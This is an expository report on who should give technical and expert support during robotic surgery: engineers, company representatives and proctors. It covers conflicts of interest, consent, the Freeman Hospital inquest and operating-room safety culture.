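When a robot acts by itself, someone who understands it should be able to help within minutes, and should be in the operating room while the robot is new to the hospital. Ideally this person is the hospital's clinical engineer, who has nothing to sell, but the manufacturer's representative often knows the machine better. Nobody seems to have studied either role in operations where a robot made its own decisions. Most of the evidence comes from interviews about implants, such as artificial joints and pacemakers, and from robots that help surgeons replace joints.

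### Engineers and representatives

Besides device representatives, manufacturers send field engineers to hospitals to repair or service the robot. One person sometimes does both jobs, but each requires different knowledge.

| | Clinical engineer | Device representative | Field engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Hospital | Manufacturer or its distributor | Manufacturer or its distributor |
| Training | Many kinds of equipment, plus a course on the robot if the hospital arranges one | One company's products and how surgeons use them | The robot's hardware and software |
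| Authority | Can usually withdraw faulty equipment from use | Advises at the surgeon's invitation | Repairs and tests the robot with the hospital's permission |
| Interest | Safe, reliable equipment; may not want to admit poor maintenance | Sales and the surgeon's goodwill | A working robot and a satisfied customer; may not want to admit a design fault |

Hospitals that use the Mako, a joint-replacement robot made by the American company Stryker, can depend heavily on a representative. The surgeon moves the robot's cutting tool by hand, and the robot keeps the tool within planned limits. Vermeulen, Caldwell and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration in Surgery*, interviewed five Australian specialists who had each supported between 250 and more than 6,000 Mako operations. A specialist attends every Mako operation, prepares the planning software, sets up the robot and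 deals with problems.

The specialist takes part in nearly every step that determines where the surgeon cuts. Before the cut, the specialist pushes the robot, which weighs about 400 kilograms, up to the table, starts the cutting sequence on the computer, and returns to unlock the arm. Finding the right position for the robot often takes trial and error, and a badly placed one can delay the operation. In *Physical and mental stress assessment during robotic-arm assisted total knee arthroplasty*, a study of robotic knee replacement, a technician changed the planned position of the implant on the surgeon's instructions. Stryker's job advertisement, *Robotics Product Specialist*, also lists preparing patients' CT scans for planning.

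The da Vinci has no company specialist in the room, according to Vermeulen and colleagues, so a hospital can run a complicated robot without a company employee at every operation. But results obtained with a representative present may not hold without one. In *The initial learning curve for the ROSA® Knee System*, surgeons reached their normal operating speed after 6 to 11 operations, and the same representative attended all of them.

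### The case for presence

Surgical products change faster than hospital staff can learn them. In *Salespeople in the Surgical Suite* (O'Connor, Pollner and Fugh-Berman, 2016), one representative said that a knee replacement typically needs eight trays of instruments, each with 30 to 60 pieces. A surgeon in Canada described equipment for repeat knee operations that had 13 trays and about 300 ways to assemble the implant. Hospitals cannot expect a nurse who sees the equipment once a month to know it as well as someone who works with it every day.

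The Canadian surgeon was one of 22 physicians interviewed by telephone for *We can’t get along without each other* (Gagliardi, Lehoux and colleagues, 2017). The physicians listed ten roles for representatives, including training, supply, troubleshooting and device assembly. A representative attended at least 95% of one surgeon's operations. Some hospitals no longer stocked their own implants, so representatives had to bring them, and surgeons depended on the company even when they knew the technique.

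Representatives may also provide continuity. In *Effects of Surgeon-Preferred Staff and Staff Turnover on Operating Time*, the surgeon's preferred representative attended about half of the 159 shoulder replacements, slightly more than the preferred nurse did.

Occasionally a representative prevents a mistake. *Device reps in theatre* (Richards, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) drew on interviews in Australia with eight surgeons, seven representatives and nine other hospital staff, including nurses. One representative warned surgeons who were about to use a plate in a place it was not designed for, and sometimes told a junior surgeon to wait until the senior one returned. Such warnings could be more valuable with an autonomous robot, because a representative who has watched it in hundreds of operations may recognise unusual behaviour before a surgeon who has used it ten times.

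None of these interview studies compared patients treated with and without a representative present. *Robotic total hip and knee arthroplasty*, a 2025 review, states that a dedicated robot technician considerably reduces the burden on surgeons and staff. That is plausible, but it equally supports using a technician employed by the hospital.

### Japan's rule on clinical engineers

Japan's telesurgery guidelines, published in English in May 2026, rely on engineers employed by hospitals. Mori and colleagues require clinical engineers in the surgical teams at both the patient's hospital and the remote surgeon's. The engineers must have experience maintaining and managing surgical robots. They must also have taken the manufacturer's course on the robot, or know at least as much as it teaches, and have completed a separate training programme for remote surgery.

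The engineer or company representative has a duty to advise on problems with the robot and help solve them. This duty explicitly excludes faults in the communication network, which are the responsibility of another department, usually the one that runs the hospital's information systems. That department must know the date and time of the operation so that the team can alert it at once if the connection fails. If possible, the hospital should also have a way to reach the telecommunications company urgently.

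This division makes sense because someone who can repair a robot arm may know little about network routing. But the surgeon might not know at first which specialist to call, since either the robot's camera or the network could cause a frozen picture. The emergency plan should therefore name one person to take the first call and bring in the other specialist if necessary.

The guidelines require the hospital to be able to contact the responsible people at the manufacturer in an emergency, but they don't require a company employee to be present. Two people who wrote the guidelines work for Japanese makers of surgical robots, so at least some people in the industry seem to accept this arrangement.

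The Japanese rule covers only telesurgery, but the need for an engineer also applies to autonomous robots, which likewise depend on software and sensors that a surgeon cannot repair. The engineer would need more training, though, because someone who knows only how to restart the robot could not tell whether its software had recognised the tissue correctly.

### Sales and payments

A representative's income may depend on what the surgeon uses. One former representative told O'Connor and colleagues that he earned no salary, only a 12.5% commission on sales. A set of external fixation equipment, which holds broken bones in place from outside the body, cost about $5,000 and earned him about $600 for an hour's operation. He was always keen to attend these operations, but sometimes suggested that the surgeon could manage less profitable ones alone. The price of the product therefore partly determined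 his attendance, which should have depended on how much help the surgeon needed.

Another former representative had recommended ceramic parts for younger patients on the grounds that they would last longer. The parts cost three times as much, and he did not know whether the claim was true. These accounts come from two people in a study of only 19 participants, mostly surgeons. But O'Connor and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors at a heart clinic used more of a company's drug-coated stents, the tubes that hold arteries open, when its representatives were present.

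With an autonomous robot, the conflict of interest could affect safety more directly. Abandoning the robot partway through an operation makes the product look bad, and the company may lose the sale of instruments the team hasn't yet opened. A representative might therefore encourage the surgeon to restart the robot once more, perhaps without noticing the bias.

Companies also pay surgeons directly. *Receipt of Industry Payments and Surgeons’ Adoption of Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (Loh, Norton and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,313 US surgeons who performed four kinds of abdominal operation on Medicare patients between 2011 and 2021. It compared how each surgeon's use of robots changed after a first payment from Intuitive Surgical with the change among surgeons who never received one.

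| Surgeons | Share of operations done with a robot, before | Share after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a payment | 0.8% | 11.6% | 10.8 points |
| Never received a payment | 0.6% | 1.4% | 0.9 points |

The difference between the two groups was 9.9 percentage points. Surgeons who received more than $10,000 went from 0.4% to 17.0%, while those who received $500 or less went from 1.5% to 3.7%.

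This does not prove that the money changed the surgeons' minds. Most payments were for education and training, so a surgeon who had already decided to use the robot would naturally receive one. Loh and colleagues could not tell which hospitals owned a robot, and a hospital that bought one might have sent its surgeons for training. They argue that the link reflects more than the cost of getting started, because larger payments had a larger effect. But a surgeon who uses the robot often may also be paid to teach others, in which case the use would have led to the payments.

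The study examined payments to surgeons and has no evidence on who was in the operating room. Still, it is a reason not to rely on the surgeon alone to limit a representative's influence, since the surgeon may have a financial tie to the same company. Someone without a financial tie, such as the clinical engineer, should help decide whether a robot that has failed is fit to use again.

### Dependence on the expert

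Several people O'Connor and colleagues interviewed thought representatives had made hospital staff less competent. An ear, nose and throat surgeon said that nobody tries to learn the equipment once a representative is always there, and suspected that the hospital spent less on training because of this. Two former representatives agreed that surgeons or staff should have been able to manage without them. One knew of a hospital that admitted no representatives and had trained its own staff to use its hip and knee implants.

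Depending on a company representative would be risky because that person might be ill, delayed or at another hospital. A representative may also leave before the difficult part, as proctors did during an operation at Freeman Hospital in Newcastle. The hospital could test whether it depends on the representative by simulating a fault while that person is absent. If nobody else could restart the robot or detach it from the patient, the hospital would not be ready to use it.

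Experts can also make the same mistake as everyone else. *Errors in handling and manufacturing of orthopaedic implants* (Fakler, Robinson and colleagues, 2007) describes how surgeons at a Berlin hospital implanted 47 artificial knees incorrectly between May 2006 and March 2007. One part of the knee was designed to be fixed with bone cement, but the surgeons used none. Staff had misread the English label "non-modular cemented" as "without cement" and had put the boxes on the wrong shelves. The company's representative supervised the stock and attended the operations, but the error continued for almost a year. By the time of the report, 30 patients had had another operation and four more were waiting for one.

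Fakler and colleagues, who relied on newspaper reports, suggest that the representative may have been misinformed. The manufacturer did not comment on the representative's role. The surgeon and nurses could also have noticed that the implant's surface was unsuitable for use without cement. An extra person adds little protection if everyone relies on the same label. With an autonomous robot, the equivalent would be a surgeon, an engineer and a representative all relying on the same wrong map of the patient's anatomy.

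Dependence can also draw representatives into work that isn't theirs. O'Connor and colleagues cite an anonymous online survey in which 38 of 43 industry representatives had given spoken instructions to a surgical team during an operation. Nine had made physical contact with the team or the patient, and 16 had felt too involved in an operation. Hospital staff in Australia told Richards and colleagues that representatives sometimes opened sterile items or checked that all the instruments were present at the end, which is a nursing task.

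Representatives may find it hard to refuse requests that go beyond their role. Gagliardi and colleagues describe an earlier US study in which 17 representatives of companies that make pacemakers and similar implants discussed their work. Doctors and nurses made such requests, including asking them to decide how to program a patient's device, and the representatives were reluctant to say no because they might lose sales.

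### Privacy and consent

Richards and colleagues report that patients usually don't know a representative will attend. A patient who sees an extra person in hospital clothing would reasonably assume the person works for the hospital. The hospital normally registers representatives as visitors, but one representative said that few people ask questions once a face is familiar. A nurse described representatives who photographed documents showing patients' details so that their company could replace stock faster, until the hospital stopped them.

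Companies have legitimate reasons to hold some of this information. In Australia, for example, companies must keep records of who received which implant, so that they can trace patients if a product proves faulty. Recordings of operations are also valuable for training an autonomous robot's software. The hospital should ask patients for separate permission for that use, since a patient might welcome technical help during the operation but not want the company to keep the video.

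Gagliardi and colleagues cite a survey, published in 2006, of the senior nurses in charge of 79 gynaecology operating theatres in the United Kingdom. 82% of the theatres had no guidelines on representatives, and only 42% obtained the patient's consent for a representative to attend. The survey is 20 years old and covers one specialty, so it is weak evidence about British hospitals today. But the Australian interviews, from 2021 and 2022, suggest that the problem persists.

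Hospitals could fix much of this by adding a few lines to the consent form that identify the company, what its employee will do and whether that person earns commission. They should also disclose on the form that the team might call in a company expert, or let one watch by video, if the robot fails, because the patient would be asleep by then and could not be asked.

### What a representative may do

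Professional bodies broadly agree on the limits. The *Revised Statement on Healthcare Industry Representatives in the Operating Room* (2016) seems to be the American College of Surgeons' latest statement. AORN, the US association of operating room nurses, set out its position in the *Position Statement on the Role of the Health Care Industry Representative* (2020) and reaffirmed it in 2025, according to the list in its *Position Statements & Guidance*.

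| Activity | American College of Surgeons | AORN |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the product | Allowed | Allowed |
| Touching the patient or working in the sterile area | Not allowed | Not allowed, and may not open sterile supplies |
| Taking part in treatment | No surgery, nursing or medical decisions | No tasks as part of the clinical team |
| Adjusting or programming a device | Allowed without touching the patient, to the surgeon's and manufacturer's specifications | Allowed with proof of training and the hospital's approval, under a physician's supervision |
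| Telling the patient | Inform the patient and obtain consent, following hospital policy and state law | Inform every patient; obtain consent where the rules require it |

The College adds that a representative's presence cannot replace training, and that the team must show before the operation that it can use the device. AORN wants the nurse to record the representative's name, company and time in the room. It applies the same limits to representatives who used to be nurses, which avoids the temptation to make an exception and let a qualified person help.

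*New statement addresses sales reps in the OR*, an article from July 2000, told hospitals to set up a system for obtaining and recording consent. AORN's wording on consent is weaker than this. The College's statement is also only guidance, and a hospital may change it.

In a briefer 2021 position quoted by Richards and colleagues, the Royal Australasian College of Surgeons says that representatives can be useful but that the surgeon must make the decisions about the patient. Richards and colleagues find this surprisingly broad because it gives surgeons little help with products they do not fully understand.

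### When only the representative understands the robot

All these rules depend on the surgeon being able to judge the advice. One Australian representative described "softly" nudging surgeons by mentioning what another surgeon had done in the same situation. The surgeon still makes the decision, but relies mainly on what the representative says.

Suppose a robot stops before cutting the duct that leads to the gallbladder and reports that it is uncertain. The representative has seen this message before and thinks the camera lens is dirty. The surgeon can test that advice by cleaning the lens and looking at the duct again. But if the representative says that the software often does this and the surgeon can safely override it, the surgeon has nothing to check. The representative has then in effect decided to continue, even if the statement is called advice.

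As a safeguard, the surgeon could say aloud what the robot is about to do and why it is safe before anyone restarts it. The representative could correct a technical mistake. If the surgeon could not explain this, the robot would stay stopped and the surgeon would finish by hand. This would take a few seconds and show whether the surgeon understood the representative's advice.

The representative may not know why the robot acted either. SRT-H, the experimental gallbladder robot, learned from thousands of demonstrations, so there is no written rule to look up for each movement. The representative could read the instruction issued by the robot's upper layer, but this would not explain why the software chose it. The representative's experience would still help, but only as a guide to how the robot usually behaves.

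Adjustments are harder to classify than advice. The College lets a representative adjust a device to the surgeon's specifications, which is reasonable for a laser whose power the surgeon has chosen. But some settings on an autonomous robot determine how it treats the patient. Reducing the kidney robot's safety margin from 6 to 4 millimetres would spare more healthy tissue, but it would give the surgeon two seconds instead of three to stop a cut towards the tumour. The surgeon should choose any setting that affects where the robot cuts, how fast it cuts or the confidence level it requires before cutting, and the robot should record who changed the setting.

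If a robot cuts by itself, only the supervising surgeon should press the start button, because pressing it starts the cut. It is fairly safe for a specialist to unlock the Mako's arm because the surgeon then guides the tool. Anyone in the room, including a representative, should be allowed to stop the robot, provided the team has agreed what happens to the instruments when it stops.

### In the room, on call or connected remotely

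Technical help does not have to come from someone in the operating room:

| Where the expert is | Problems the expert can help with | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| In the operating room | Set-up, unusual behaviour and faults from the moment they begin | Long hours with little to do; staff may stop learning |
| On call in the building | Restarts, cables, video and checks before the robot is used again | Arrives after the first minutes; may be busy elsewhere |
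| Connected remotely | Error codes, settings and software records | Cannot touch the robot; needs a secure connection |

Having an engineer or company representative in the room costs money and also poses a medical risk. AORN advises hospitals to limit the number of people in the room during an operation, and their movement, because both increase contamination of the air. This matters particularly in joint replacement, where an infection can mean another operation.

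Remote help often follows help in person. One of the Canadian physicians said that a representative usually attended the first few operations with a new device and was then available by telephone, flying back if necessary. This pattern is sensible for a robot that has become reliable. But a telephone call is useless if nobody in the room can carry out the instructions, and a representative who has to travel may arrive too late to help the patient on the table.

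A company that can connect to the robot itself could find a software fault faster, but intruders might use the same connection. Mori and colleagues require the maintenance company to submit a plan for the hospital's approval that covers how it will connect, who will have administrative rights and what procedures they will follow. An autonomous robot needs a further restriction that prevents anyone outside the room from installing software, changing its settings or starting it moving while it is attached to a patient.

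For an established robot, the best compromise is to keep an engineer on call in the building. The engineer should know when the robot is in use, do only work that can be interrupted, and be able to reach the room within about five minutes. Until the engineer arrives, the people in the room must make the patient safe, so they still need to know how to stop and detach the robot.

### How often a hospital needs an engineer

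In the US database, 10.4% of the 10,624 reports described an interruption. With about 1.75 million operations performed, that is about one reported interruption per 1,600 operations. Hospitals that kept their own counts of faults found a malfunction in roughly one operation in 30, almost 50 times the rate of reported interruptions.

Two factors of similar size multiply to produce the roughly 47-fold gap between the hospitals' malfunction rate and the database's interruption rate. Hospitals' own counts include many faults that nobody reported to the database, so their malfunction rate is about 6.5 times higher (3% compared with 0.46%). Most malfunctions also do not interrupt the operation, and the database contains about 7.3 malfunction reports for every interruption. The split is approximate because some interruptions were probably recorded under injuries.

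In the hospital studies, faults led to conversion in 0.9% of operations, or about one in 110. A conversion always interrupts the operation, so the rate of interruptions for the older robots in those studies was probably closer to one in 100 than one in 1,600, though neither figure is the true rate.

For a hospital that performs 400 robotic operations a year, the different rates would mean:

| Event | Rate | Expected number | Staff the hospital needs |
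|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption, as reported to the database | 1 in 1,600 | One every four years | A team that practises, because it will rarely meet a real case |
| Conversion because of a fault, in hospital studies | 1 in 110 | Three or four a year | A surgeon who can finish by hand |
| Fault in the robot itself, in the Tokyo study | 1 in 136 | About three a year | An engineer on call |
| Any malfunction, in hospital studies | 1 in 30 | About 13 a year | Bedside staff who can replace instruments |

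Most of the 13 malfunctions would be broken instruments, which do not need an engineer. In the US database, 7.4% of reports concerned system errors or lost images, the faults most likely to need an engineer. If the same share applied to the hospital's malfunctions, it would have about one such fault a year. The Tokyo study suggests about three, although none of its system faults needed more than a restart.

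If each operation lasted three hours, an engineer who attended all 400 would spend 1,200 hours a year in the room to deal with one to three faults. That is a poor use of the engineer's time when being on call would work almost as well. So a robot that has a good record and is steered by a surgeon does not justify keeping an engineer in the room for every operation.

New robots that act on their own can be far less reliable. The PEDRA blood-vessel robot at first stopped in half its operations, and in one early series surgeons abandoned the ROBODOC bone-milling robot in about a third of operations. At these rates, an engineer in the room would have a problem to work on in every second or third operation, and could also learn how the robot fails.

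The hospital then has to decide when the engineer can stop attending operations. After 30 operations in a row without a fault that needed an engineer, the true rate of such faults could still be as high as about one in ten. After 300, the upper limit would be about one in 100. Few hospitals would reach 300 quickly, but ten using the same robot and software could do so with 30 operations each if they shared their records. A major software update should restart the count, because the updated robot may fail in new ways.

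## What did the Freeman Hospital inquest show about expert advisers?

The inquest into Stephen Pettitt's death showed that experts in the room may do little to help a patient if they can leave unnoticed and have no right to act. Pettitt, aged 69, died in 2015 after a robotic heart operation at the Freeman Hospital in Newcastle. Two proctors came to guide the surgeon but left before the operation ended, and they could not lawfully have taken over even if they had stayed. The surgeon steers the robot used, a da Vinci, so the case concerns human skill and planning and offers no evidence on software mistakes.

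### The operation

Pettitt had a leaking mitral valve, which lies between the two left chambers of the heart. According to the Oxford Times, an expert told the inquest that conventional open surgery would have carried a 1–2% risk of death. The lead surgeon, Sukumaran Nair, instead offered a robotic operation, which was the first of its kind in the UK and Nair's first. *Robotic surgery and the coroner*, an article by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, reports that Pettitt knew it would be the hospital's first.

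Nair had practised alone on a simulator and watched other surgeons perform similar operations, but he had no face-to-face training on the robot. The inquest heard that he had declined training (BBC News, *Robot surgery experts 'left theatre before end of heart operation'*) and that he later told a colleague he could have done more practice runs. During a valve repair, a clamp cuts off the heart's blood supply. Nair's clamp times had been long in earlier operations through small cuts, which was a warning because a new method was likely to take even longer.

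The month before the operation, Nair asked Simon Haynes, the clinical director for heart and chest surgery, for permission to go ahead. Haynes agreed "slightly hesitantly", knowing that proctors would be there. Their expected presence may have made the gap in Nair's training look less serious.

During the operation, the team found misaligned stitches, and Nair could not correctly position the ring that supports the repaired valve. Blood covered the camera. A tear in the wall between the heart's two upper chambers forced the team to open the chest, according to Eastern Eye's *Heart surgeon 'turned down' training on pioneering robot*. By the end, the clamp had been on for more than six hours. David Anderson, a heart surgeon who gave expert evidence, said that doctors become increasingly nervous about the heart after two or three hours. Pettitt's heart was working very poorly when the operation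 finished. His other organs then failed, and he died days later.

The hospital's robotics coordinator told the inquest that the proctors left partway through the operation without any staff knowing. It is unclear whether the stitches had already gone wrong by then, although the family's statement implies that the difficulties came afterwards.

Sources also disagree about who the proctors were. *Heart-breaking robotic surgery* (2018), by Kingsley Napley, another law firm, describes them as experts "from Da Vinci", which makes them sound like company staff. Penningtons Manches Cooper describes surgical and anaesthetic proctors Nair had arranged. The second account fits the other evidence better, since the inquest discussed their lack of medical registration. If one of the two proctors was an anaesthetist, only the other could have advised on the stitches.

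The reported dates of the operation also conflict. The Oxford Times gives February 2015 and BBC News gives March. An operation at the end of February and a death in early March would fit both. Kingsley Napley gives November 2015, which is probably a mistake, because the inquest took place in November 2018.

### The coroner's findings

An inquest establishes how someone died and does not decide who is liable. The coroner, Karen Dilks, concluded that Pettitt died from complications of the operation and "in part, because the operation was undertaken with robotic assistance". According to BBC News' *Newcastle robot surgery inquest*, the inquest heard that he would more likely than not have survived conventional surgery.

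Two facts about the preparations matter most here. On the last day it emerged that the proctors, who had flown in from abroad, were not registered with the General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses doctors in the UK. They could advise but not operate. The team had also not agreed when it would abandon the robot and open the chest.

Dilks said that the hospital trust, the public body that runs the Freeman, should have a policy on how it recruits proctors and what it expects of them. She also criticised the lack of any benchmark for training in new procedures, and warned of a risk of further deaths. She said she would ask the Royal College of Surgeons and the Department of Health to consider national guidelines. The official record, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Stephen Pettitt* (2019), dates her formal report to 25 January 2019, but Penningtons Manches Cooper dates it to November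 2018.

### Four meanings of "an expert is present"

Haynes knew that proctors would be present, but that can mean at least four things:

| Meaning | Question to ask | At the Freeman Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Being there | Is the expert in the room when the operation starts? | Yes |
| Staying | Will the expert remain until the operation is over? | No |
| Competence | Can the expert do this operation with this robot? | Apparently, at least for a surgical proctor |
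| Authority | May the expert take over? | No |

Once the robotic repair was in difficulty, nobody in the room was both trained and permitted to complete it. Nair was entitled to operate but had little preparation to use the robot. The proctors knew the robot, and the inquest evidence does not seem to have cast doubt on their skill, but they were not entitled to touch the patient. The team did have a surgeon qualified to finish by open surgery, so conversion was the only rescue that required no outside help.

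An expert who is only allowed to advise looks the same as one who is allowed to step in, so people can easily overlook the difference. Even the Penningtons Manches Cooper article says that a proctor is there to observe and to intervene if something seems to be going wrong. Staff at the Freeman may have assumed the same.

### What longer attendance could have changed

If the proctors had stayed, they could have explained how to correct the stitches or urged Nair to open the chest sooner. This could have saved Pettitt's life, but only if they had given the right advice in time and Nair had followed it. A registered surgical proctor who stayed could also have taken the controls and placed the stitches.

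A proctor's presence could not have made up for Nair's lack of training. A proctor usually sees a badly placed stitch only once it is in the tissue, and correcting it prolongs the time the heart has no blood supply. Supervised practice might have prevented the error or shown that Nair was not ready. An expert would therefore probably have done the most good weeks earlier, by refusing to proctor the operation until Nair had trained.

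Because the clamp was on for so long, the team needed a rule for when to convert to open surgery. The latest moment to convert is the longest acceptable clamp time minus the time needed to finish the repair by hand. If a team wanted to keep the clamp on for no more than three hours and expected the open repair to take 90 minutes, it would have to convert once the clamp had been on for 90 minutes, even if the robotic repair seemed nearly done. Any staff member with a clock could apply this rule, whether or not a proctor was in the room.

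A time limit would probably have helped more than any other measure available on the day. It would not have prevented the first misplaced stitch, and conversion has its own risks, but Nair would not have had to judge, in the middle of a difficult operation, whether a few more minutes might be enough.

### Rules for proctors since the inquest

The trust stopped its robotic heart programme immediately after Pettitt's death. It also dismissed Nair, who was working in Scotland by the time of the inquest and no longer used robots. Police investigated, but no criminal charges followed. The trust's medical director apologised and said the trust had changed its process and training requirements for new procedures and had already largely dealt with the coroner's concerns.

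As the inquest ended, the Royal College of Surgeons of England agreed that much clearer guidelines were necessary and said that most hospital trusts already had their own rules for new techniques (*RCS statement on need for national guidelines*, 2018). Richards, Cousins and colleagues replied in *Effective national guidance for the introduction of innovative surgeries is lacking* (2018) that little was known about how common those rules were, what they contained or whether anyone used them. The Department of Health had recommended in 2003 that a trust committee approve every new procedure before its first use on patients.

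The Royal College of Surgeons of England published general guidance on surgical innovation in May 2019. The guidance covered training, consent and oversight, and stressed the role of mentors. In the announcement, *RCS sets out new guidance for introducing surgical innovations* (2019), a council member said there was no place for the "maverick surgeon" who goes ahead without proper training or review by colleagues.

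The heart and chest surgeons' own society addressed the Freeman's failings more directly. *Proctoring in Cardiac and Thoracic Surgery*, which Woolley and Billing wrote on its behalf, covers all four meanings of presence. The proctor should have GMC registration, an honorary contract with the hospital and enough experience to intervene. The proctor should be physically present for the entire operation and ideally stay a little longer in case of immediate complications. Before each operation, the proctor and the local team must discuss when the proctor would step in and when they would convert. The proctor should also confirm beforehand that the surgeon has had suitable training.

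If the proctor cannot stay, Woolley and Billing want the team to consider converting to a more conventional operation. This rule is sensible, but it would have failed at the Freeman because nobody noticed the proctor leave. A proctor should therefore have to tell the surgeon before leaving and wait for an answer. The same rule should apply to the hospital's own staff. Patient Safety Learning's *Prevention of future deaths report* (2022) describes a coroner's concerns about a senior surgeon in London who left an operation early without properly telling the team why. That hospital had no effective system for monitoring when a surgeon left.

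The Royal College of Surgeons of England's current guidance, *Robotic-assisted surgery* (2025), is far more specific about training than anything in place in 2015. It recommends that surgeons practise for at least 30 hours on a simulator or in a laboratory, score above 90%, and watch at least two of the proctor's operations. They then perform ten operations under a proctor before working independently, or five if they have completed a robotic fellowship. An outside proctor must have performed more than 100 procedures on the same robot, have at least five years' experience as a consultant, and know the non-robotic version of the operation. Patients should be told whether a proctor will be present. The College calls its numbers indicative because long-term evidence is sparse.

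The College is less exact than Woolley and Billing about staying and conversion. It expects the same proctor to attend every supervised operation, but its section on proctors does not explicitly require the proctor to stay until the end or to agree a conversion point.

The College considers it essential that the proctor can take control at any time during a surgeon's early operations. But it says that a proctor from Europe or the United States still cannot legally take over part of an operation, which puts the patient, the surgeon and the hospital in "great jeopardy". It wants the GMC to offer visiting proctors temporary registration for three to six months.

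A route of this kind already exists, at least for some proctors. An amendment to the Medical Act, *New arrangements for registration of persons*, lets the GMC register a visiting "eminent specialist" for up to 26 weeks in any five years. It was in force before Pettitt's operation. Applicants need a certificate from the Royal College of Surgeons of England, which asks for at least eight weeks' notice. The College's *Visiting Specialists* lists demonstrating a specialist procedure as an example of a suitable visit. The hospital might therefore have been able to arrange authority for the Freeman proctors if they counted as eminent. But Nair sought permission only the month before the operation, which would have been too late under today's notice period.

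The UK also has no defined national standards for proctors' responsibilities, training and governance, according to Harris, Shakir and colleagues (2026) in *Expert consensus on robotic colorectal surgery proctoring in the UK*. Twelve of the 20 bowel surgeons they invited took part and agreed on 30 statements. One is that proctors should take a course in teaching robotic surgery, since an excellent surgeon may still be a poor teacher. All 12 were proctors, so the statements show what proctors consider good practice. They do not show whether having a proctor present makes patients safer.

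### Lessons for autonomous robots

The College's guidance describes robots that perform preprogrammed tasks as probably a long way off, although US regulators had already cleared bone-milling robots that do so. Hospitals that use such machines will have to make their own changes to the rules for proctors.

Authority also needs to be settled in advance for the kidney robot, and more urgently. Pettitt's operation lasted for hours, so a proctor who could only speak would have had time to persuade the surgeon. With the kidney robot, there would be three seconds to stop a bad cut, hardly enough for a proctor to warn the surgeon and for the surgeon to react. A visiting proctor should therefore be allowed to stop the robot, like anyone else in the room, even if the proctor lacks the registration needed to continue the operation by hand.

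Competence is harder to define for a proctor of an autonomous robot. Besides knowing how to operate with the robot, as a da Vinci proctor must, the proctor needs to know how its software tends to fail. Nobody will have seen 100 operations with a robot that has just come on the market, so for the first patients the hospital may need both a surgeon who knows the operation and an engineer who knows the robot. It would then have to decide beforehand what each of them has the authority to order.

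The conversion rule also needs a second trigger. A time limit still makes sense when an organ has no blood supply, but an autonomous robot can be unreliable long before time runs out. A team could agree to finish by hand once the supervisor has rejected, say, three of the robot's plans in a row. The number would have to be based on testing and set before the operation, when nobody is under pressure to give the robot another try.

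## How does the presence of these people affect a hospital's safety culture?

Nobody seems to have measured whether a hospital's safety culture changes when a supervising surgeon or an engineer joins a robotic operation. Research on robots steered by surgeons shows that they make it harder for team members to see and hear each other, and one small study suggests that training staff together reduces interruptions. An extra person will probably help if the team has agreed what that person should watch for and when to speak up. Otherwise, everyone may assume that somebody else is watching the robot.

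### How researchers measure safety culture

Safety culture consists of habits and beliefs, so researchers have to measure it indirectly. They ask staff about it, watch them work, count the incidents they report, or record whole operations.

The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire, which researchers have used for about two decades, asks staff about teamwork, safety, job satisfaction, stress, management and working conditions. It measures what people believe, but a nurse who believes in speaking up may still keep quiet when a senior surgeon is in a hurry. Averages can also hide differences between professions. Zullo, McCarroll and colleagues used the questionnaire at a community hospital for *Safety Culture in the Gynecology Robotics Operating Room* (2014). Surgeons and surgical technicians rated communication very highly, while nurse anaesthetists gave it the lowest rating, calling it only adequate.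 Nurse anaesthetists were also the least represented group, since only a third of them completed the questionnaire.

Observers in the operating room can count flow disruptions, which are anything that interrupts the natural course of the operation. In *Using Flow Disruptions to Examine System Safety in Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, Alfred, Cohen and colleagues (2021) sort these disruptions into eight categories, such as communication, equipment and training. They score each disruption 0 if it might affect the operation, 1 if it does, and 2 if it increases the risk to the patient.

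Disruptions are so common that even a small study will find many. *Surgical flow disruptions during robotic-assisted radical prostatectomy* (Dru, Anger and colleagues, 2017) recorded 9.2 an hour, and 14.7 an hour while the team was docking the robot. Serious events are far rarer. If faults lead to conversion in 0.9% of operations, as in the older hospital studies, an observer would see about six such conversions in 680 operations.

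But disruptions do not necessarily harm patients. *Team interactions in robotic-assisted surgery* (Nyein, Canady and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 54 studies, one of which found that disruptions lengthened operations by more than 32%. *Associations of flow disruptions with patient, staff, and process outcomes* (Koch, Quartucci and colleagues, 2023) linked disruptions to a heavier workload for staff but, as Nyein and colleagues note, found no direct link to complications.

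The number of disruptions can also rise as a hospital becomes safer. Alfred and colleagues' scheme counts any instruction to a team member about the operation, and any pause in which the surgeon works out the next step. An engineer who explains an error message would add to the total, and so would a supervising surgeon who stops the robot to check the anatomy.

Incident reports have a similar problem, because they depend on what staff choose to report. If a hospital's reports rise from 10 to 30 in a year, the robot may have become less reliable, or staff may have become more willing to report. The hospital could tell these apart by comparing the reports with an independent count, such as the robot's error log.

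Recordings don't depend on anyone filing a report. *Bringing the patient voice into the operating room* (Etherington, Lê and colleagues, 2022) describes the OR Black Box, which The Ottawa Hospital has used since 2018. It combines video and sound from the room with the keyhole camera's picture, the patient's vital signs and the noise level. Such a recording could show that a surgeon had to ask three times for an instrument, which staff would be unlikely to report. Someone would still have to ask why a worried nurse said nothing, because the recording could not show the reason.

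Patients interviewed by the Ottawa researchers valued the transparency of recording but wanted to know what the researchers would study and how the hospital would protect their privacy. The hospital now explains both at an appointment several weeks before surgery. Staff would need similar assurances, because they might speak less freely if they expected managers to use a recording against them.

Researchers also use the same words for different things. Nyein and colleagues found that "communication" could mean the length of delays, the sending of images or how well staff thought they had talked. This makes the results hard to combine. A hospital that reads that a product "improves communication" should ask what the researchers measured.

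### What a robot does to a team

In ordinary surgery, the surgeon stands at the table and can hear the heart monitor's tone change or see that the assistant looks worried. Clanahan and Awad (2023) explain in *How Does Robotic-Assisted Surgery Change OR Safety Culture?* that a console removes many of these cues. With their head in the viewer, the surgeon cannot see the robot's arms collide or the patient's blood pressure fall. Colleagues can leave the room or change shifts without the surgeon noticing, much as the proctors left unnoticed at the Freeman Hospital.

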